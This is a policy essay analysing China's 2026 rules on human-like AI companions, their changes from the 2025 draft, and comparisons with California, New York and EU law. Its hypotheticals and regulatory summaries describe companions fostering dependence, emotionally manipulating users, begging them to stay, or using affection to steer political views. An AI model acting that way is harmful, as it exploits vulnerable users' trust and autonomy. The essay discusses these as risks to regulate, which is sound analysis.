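The best evidence that the regulator is concerned with more than ideology is the number of duties with no political use, such as letting a user leave to go to bed. Singer and Sheehan saw the draft as a move well beyond China's early focus on internet content controls, towards a wider range of social risks. The legal scholar Winston Ma, whom Lai and Cheon cite, called it a shift from "content safety" to "emotional safety". Lawyers at Han Kun (2026) similarly describe the Measures as the first rules to make "anthropomorphic inducement" the core risk. They say an AI designed to meet someone's emotional needs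 over a long period may change from a neutral tool into a means of influence or even manipulation.

The agencies weakened several protective provisions while they lengthened the list of political offences. They dropped the duties to assess each user's dependence and to have a human take over in a suicidal crisis, though both changes can be defended as protective. They also removed the safety condition from Article 6 while adding small children to it, which is harder to defend. The practical effect may be small, because Article 22 still requires a safety assessment at launch.

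Zhang, the South China Morning Post reporter who wrote about users' "emotional void", makes a different criticism, that policymakers address misuse only superficially. The Measures restrict the product but do not address the loneliness that brought people to it. That is a fair complaint about China's wider policy, but it is little evidence of the purpose of these rules, because a regulation of companies is unlikely to fund counselling.

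### Controlling ideas in private conversation

The Communist Party has long treated control of public expression as a matter of security. People now discuss the news, their grievances and their country's history with AI, in chats that moderators of public posts would not see. To apply its usual limits there, the state has to make providers enforce them inside the conversation.

Much of the text fits this argument. Article 1 lists national security and the public interest before the rights of citizens, and Article 8 begins with political content and covers text that is never shared outside the chat. The draft mentioned core socialist values twice, as a feature of the "ecosystem" regulators hoped providers would build and as a standard for training data. The final text keeps the data standard but replaces the first mention with a ban on output that violates those values. Lai and Cheon see the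 rules as part of a longer tradition in which China makes platforms responsible for content and extends moral regulation into exchanges that appear private.

The political and emotional rules can also reinforce each other. Suppose a man tells his AI companion that a hospital mistreated his father and that local officials covered it up. If the companion sympathises and agrees, the provider may worry that it is spreading a rumour and accommodating the user too much. The provider's safest option is to have the companion change the subject or recommend an official complaints channel. The man then loses a sympathetic listener on the subject that troubles him most, although neither set of rules clearly requires this.

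Yet the state already had most of this control. The 2023 rules on generative AI require every public chatbot to respect core socialist values, and they ban much the same content. The Measures also exclude question-answering services without sustained emotional interaction, although people would naturally use such services to ask about politics. The Measures add few political duties specific to companions, beyond a safety assessment when a risk may affect national security, even though one could argue that a beloved companion persuades better than a search tool and so needs stricter political rules. Ideological control explains why Article 8 begins as it does, but not why the agencies wrote a new regulation with rules on goodbyes and two-hour notices.

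### Steering AI towards approved uses

Chen Liang, who heads the AI law school at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, gives the clearest account of the Measures as industrial policy. Chen told Economic Information Daily that the Measures would push companies away from extreme immersion and user "stickiness" and towards healthy interaction with boundaries, and that resources would then flow to applications with real social value.

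The argument depends on the assumptions that companies left alone will invest in attachment because it is profitable, and that the state prefers them to invest in useful services. Making attachment more expensive to offer, while exempting work tools, shifts engineers and money toward useful services. The state's economic planners co-signed the Measures, which supports this argument, as do the testing sandbox and the list of excluded services. Lai and Cheon describe Chinese AI policy more generally as aiming both to drive economic change and to help govern society.

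The July 2026 closures seem to fit, since at least one analyst thought the companies were already turning to paid productivity tools. But the state may welcome the closures even if it did not plan them.

A more serious problem is that companionship is an approved use. The "AI Plus" policy, which 董 and 汪 quote, lists companion-type applications in the same phrase as efficiency-boosting ones. The Measures also let adults spend every evening with an AI partner. If the agencies had wanted adults to spend those hours working, they could have copied the time limits on minors' video games. Instead, they softened the two-hour notice. Industrial policy therefore explains the exemptions and encouragement better than it explains the bans.

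### Defending family and social ties

Several provisions treat a user's relationships as something to protect. Providers may not damage them by accommodating the user or inducing dependence, may not aim to replace social contact, and must call a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in danger. Xin Yanyan, the Fudan University researcher, concludes from the draft that Chinese regulators see the user as a "relational subject", a person embedded in social ties and shared values. On this view, an AI may offer company and support as long as it doesn't harm the user's interests or real relationships.

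Shi Jia makes a similar case in the state magazine Outlook. Shi argues that the rules correct the values of technology development at the source and protect people's "subjectivity", roughly their standing as people who direct their own lives. In Shi's view, technology should serve real human bonds and the full growth of a person's character.

However, two changes from the draft weaken this reading. The draft banned services that damage "social interpersonal relationships", which could cover a general decline in sociability. The final text refers to the user's own real relationships, so the concern is closer to individual harm. The agencies also dropped the ban on simulating older people's relatives, which they would probably have kept if their main purpose had been to defend real families.

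China's population has been shrinking since 2022, and the government wants more marriages and births and pays subsidies to parents. Some people might therefore suspect that the rules are also meant to raise marriage and birth rates, because adults who are content with an AI partner would be less likely to marry, and fewer marriages mean fewer births. But there is little evidence that AI partners make people less likely to marry, beyond remarks such as the one by the JiangYu user who thought she might rather not date than settle for less than the AI.

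None of the Measures' 32 articles mentions marriage or births, and neither subject is among the four dangers that the CAC's official named when explaining the Measures. The age limit is also wrong for a policy meant to encourage marriage. The ban on AI partners ends at 18, but Chinese women cannot marry until 20 and men until 22, so the ban covers only people who are too young to marry.

Officials could have an unpublished demographic motive, and one of the four dangers, worsening ethical problems, is vague enough to include it. A drafting record or an official speech linking AI companions to marriage would be evidence of that motive. Without such evidence, the demographic claim is a guess, though it is consistent with China's wider population policy.

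### What the changes to the draft favour

| 2025 draft | Final text | What the change suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on excessive accommodation | Ban added | Psychological protection |
| Call to a contact about money only for older users | Call for users of any age | Psychological protection |
| Human takeover in a suicidal crisis | Dropped | Lower costs for companies, or doubts that takeovers help |
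| Shorter list of political offences | Adds subversion, historical nihilism and core socialist values | Control of ideas |
| Training data should reflect traditional culture | Dropped | Less interest in shaping ideas through data |
| No list of excluded services | Work, teaching and research tools excluded if not emotional | Approved uses |
| Two encouraged fields, once safety is shown | Four fields, without that condition | Approved uses |
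| AI partners for minors with a guardian's consent | Banned | Protection of children, and perhaps family ties |
| No simulated relatives for older people | Allowed | Less weight on defending family ties |

The additions concern psychological harm and political content, while most of the deletions make the rules easier for companies to follow. This pattern is a better basis for choosing between the readings than a count of the rows, because some changes matter far more than others. A duty may also have been dropped because of complaints about cost, in which case its removal is not evidence of the rules' purpose.

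The readings also explain different aspects of the rules. Concern about psychological harm best explains why the agencies wrote new rules at all. Political control explains the limits that every Chinese AI service must observe, and industrial policy explains why the agencies relaxed so much of the draft. The concern for social ties helps explain what the agencies count as harm. A doctor might not worry about a contented woman who talks only to her AI, but an official who regards human relationships as part of a healthy life would. The demographic claim is not needed to explain any of these provisions.

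### "Upward and good"

Article 3 commits the state to encouraging innovation, supervising services according to type and risk, and promoting services that are "upward and good" (向上向善). The agencies substituted this last goal for the one in the draft, which was to prevent "abuse and loss of control".

The phrase is common in Chinese internet regulation. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms use it in the same article that requires mainstream values and "positive energy". Article 3 uses it to describe what the state should promote, so a provider can hardly violate it, and it has no penalty of its own. It could still influence how officials interpret vaguer words elsewhere, such as "excessive" accommodation or an "unreasonable" decision.

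A 28-year-old man might leave a demanding job and "lie flat", Chinese slang for opting out of competition, while still sleeping well and seeing his friends. One AI companion might urge him every day to apply for jobs, while another keeps him company on slow afternoons. If neither makes him dependent or harms him, Article 8 allows both. An official looking for "upward" services would probably prefer the first, although the second may suit the man better.

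The standards expert Fan Kefeng told Economic Information Daily that these services should keep developing towards "AI for good" and put people first. Few people would disagree with that aim, but more would disagree about what is good for a particular person. Xin, who favours building values into AI, acknowledges that it is hard to align a system with people's values because they vary and may conflict.

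### Whose influence the rules limit

The Measures apply to anyone who offers a human-like service to the public, and a Japanese translation of the full text contains no exemption for state bodies. If a city government ran a companion service for older residents that made them dependent on it and damaged their friendships, the service would break Article 8 just as a company's would, but the agencies responsible for acting against it are part of the same state.

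The rules leave a larger gap where the influence serves a political end the state approves of. A companion might use a lonely student's affection to direct her political behaviour by telling her, "I'm so proud of you when you defend our country online." Article 8(6) bans emotional manipulation only when it leads to an unreasonable decision and harms the user's lawful interests, and officials are unlikely to see either in a patriotic comment. If the companion used the same warmth to get her to sign a petition for a jailed lawyer, the provider would have good reason to fear breaking the ban on political content.

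The Measures thus restrict the use of affection to exploit customers, and they restrict dissent however gently a companion expresses it. But they leave room for companions to use affection to persuade users towards views the state approves of. This gap in the text is not evidence that officials have asked any company to use companions this way.

The restriction on sharing chats with third parties has a similar gap, because it does not apply where the law provides otherwise. China's Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security services collect data for criminal or national security investigations. The restriction therefore protects users' chats more from advertisers than from the state. Police in other countries can also obtain private messages, but how well users are protected depends on who must approve a request and whether a court can refuse it,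 and the Measures address neither.

Chinese commentary on the rules focuses more on companies. In an interview published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Xin said that users give technology companies emotional data for free, and that regulators must define how far platforms may intervene in users' lives. Xin also asked how to balance users' autonomy against necessary protection, a question that also applies to the officials who tell platforms when to intervene.

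### California and New York

Two American states regulated AI companions before China did, and comparing their laws with China's helps show which rules are particular to China and which any government might adopt for these products. New York's first law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025, according to the governor's announcement in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period* records that its annual reporting duty begins on 1 July 2027. The California law covers any operator that makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*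 (2025). Like the Measures, it applies according to where the users are.

New York and California both passed stricter laws to protect children in autumn 2026. California now requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children every year, publish the results and submit to independent audits (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026). Its new laws also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

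The New York State Legislature's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* adds Article 48 to the law that contains the state's earlier rules. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bans a dozen features for users under 18. These include pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and building emotional dependency.

| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the companion is AI | All users | Minors, and adults whom it might mislead | All users, at least every three hours |
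| Reminder about time | All users, after two hours | Minors, to take a break every three hours | None in the 2025 law |
| Suicidal user | Comfort, help, and a call to a guardian or emergency contact | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service |
| Inducing dependence | Restricted for all ages | Clause on rewards for minors dropped from SB 243 | Banned for minors from 2027 |
| Checks on the provider | Safety report to the provincial CAC office | Published assessments and independent audits of risks to children | Public website for complaints |
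| Enforcement | Orders and fines by government agencies | Lawsuits by injured users under SB 243 | Court action by the attorney general |

The overlap between the Chinese and American rules is probably not a coincidence. Singer and Sheehan note that Chinese policy experts follow American regulation closely and often adapt parts they find useful. AI notices, time reminders and crisis responses are therefore weak evidence about China's political system, since two elected American legislatures adopted them too.

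Xin compares the 2025 American laws with the Chinese draft. In Xin's account, the American laws leave the choice to adults and treat AI as a neutral tool, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and regulates how their relationship with the AI is designed.

The history of SB 243 partly supports this. Its first version would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government intervention, and legislators removed the clause. They also removed a requirement for outside audits after industry groups complained about the cost. Xin adds that American courts have treated computer code as speech and protected platforms' editorial choices, which makes it harder to regulate how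 a chatbot talks.

However, the autumn laws have made the contrast less sharp. California has revived independent audits, at least for risks to children, and New York will ban emotional dependency for minors. China is also no longer alone in requiring assessments. California's developers must publish theirs, while a Chinese provider sends its report to the CAC office, which shares it with other departments. The Measures do not require anyone to publish it.

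New York's new law also lets the attorney general seek strong remedies, including damages, shutdown of the chatbot and destruction of data (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A Chinese agency can order a provider to stop a service without going to court, whereas the attorney general has to sue. The 2025 New York law allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so two days of penalties could cost a company about as much as the highest fine under the Measures.

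The two systems also check users' ages differently. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York providers must offer several methods, including one that does not rely on a government identity document, and must delete the age data afterwards. The Measures do not guarantee adults an alternative to their identity cards.

Despite these overlaps, the Chinese rules differ from both American systems in four ways. They limit what a companion may say about politics and history and what its training data may contain, which supports the interpretation about control of ideas. They also name the uses for which the state wants more human-like AI, which supports the interpretation about approved uses. In addition, they restrict services from inducing dependence in adults, and they bring a user's family or chosen contact into a crisis, where the American laws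 refer the user to a professional service. These last two differences reflect the view that a person's relationships are part of their welfare, and that the state may protect those relationships even when the person has not asked.

Like China, the European Union protects adults as well as children from manipulation. Its AI Act bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. China goes further by treating dependence and damaged relationships as harms in themselves, without requiring proof that the user made a bad decision.

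California's SB 243 does not forbid an AI companion from begging a 30-year-old user to stay. She can sue only if the company breaks one of the duties the law does impose and she can show a real injury, such as a decline in her mental health. She can then seek her losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher. China's Measures make the plea illegal but give her no right to compensation, so she has to rely on officials to enforce the ban.
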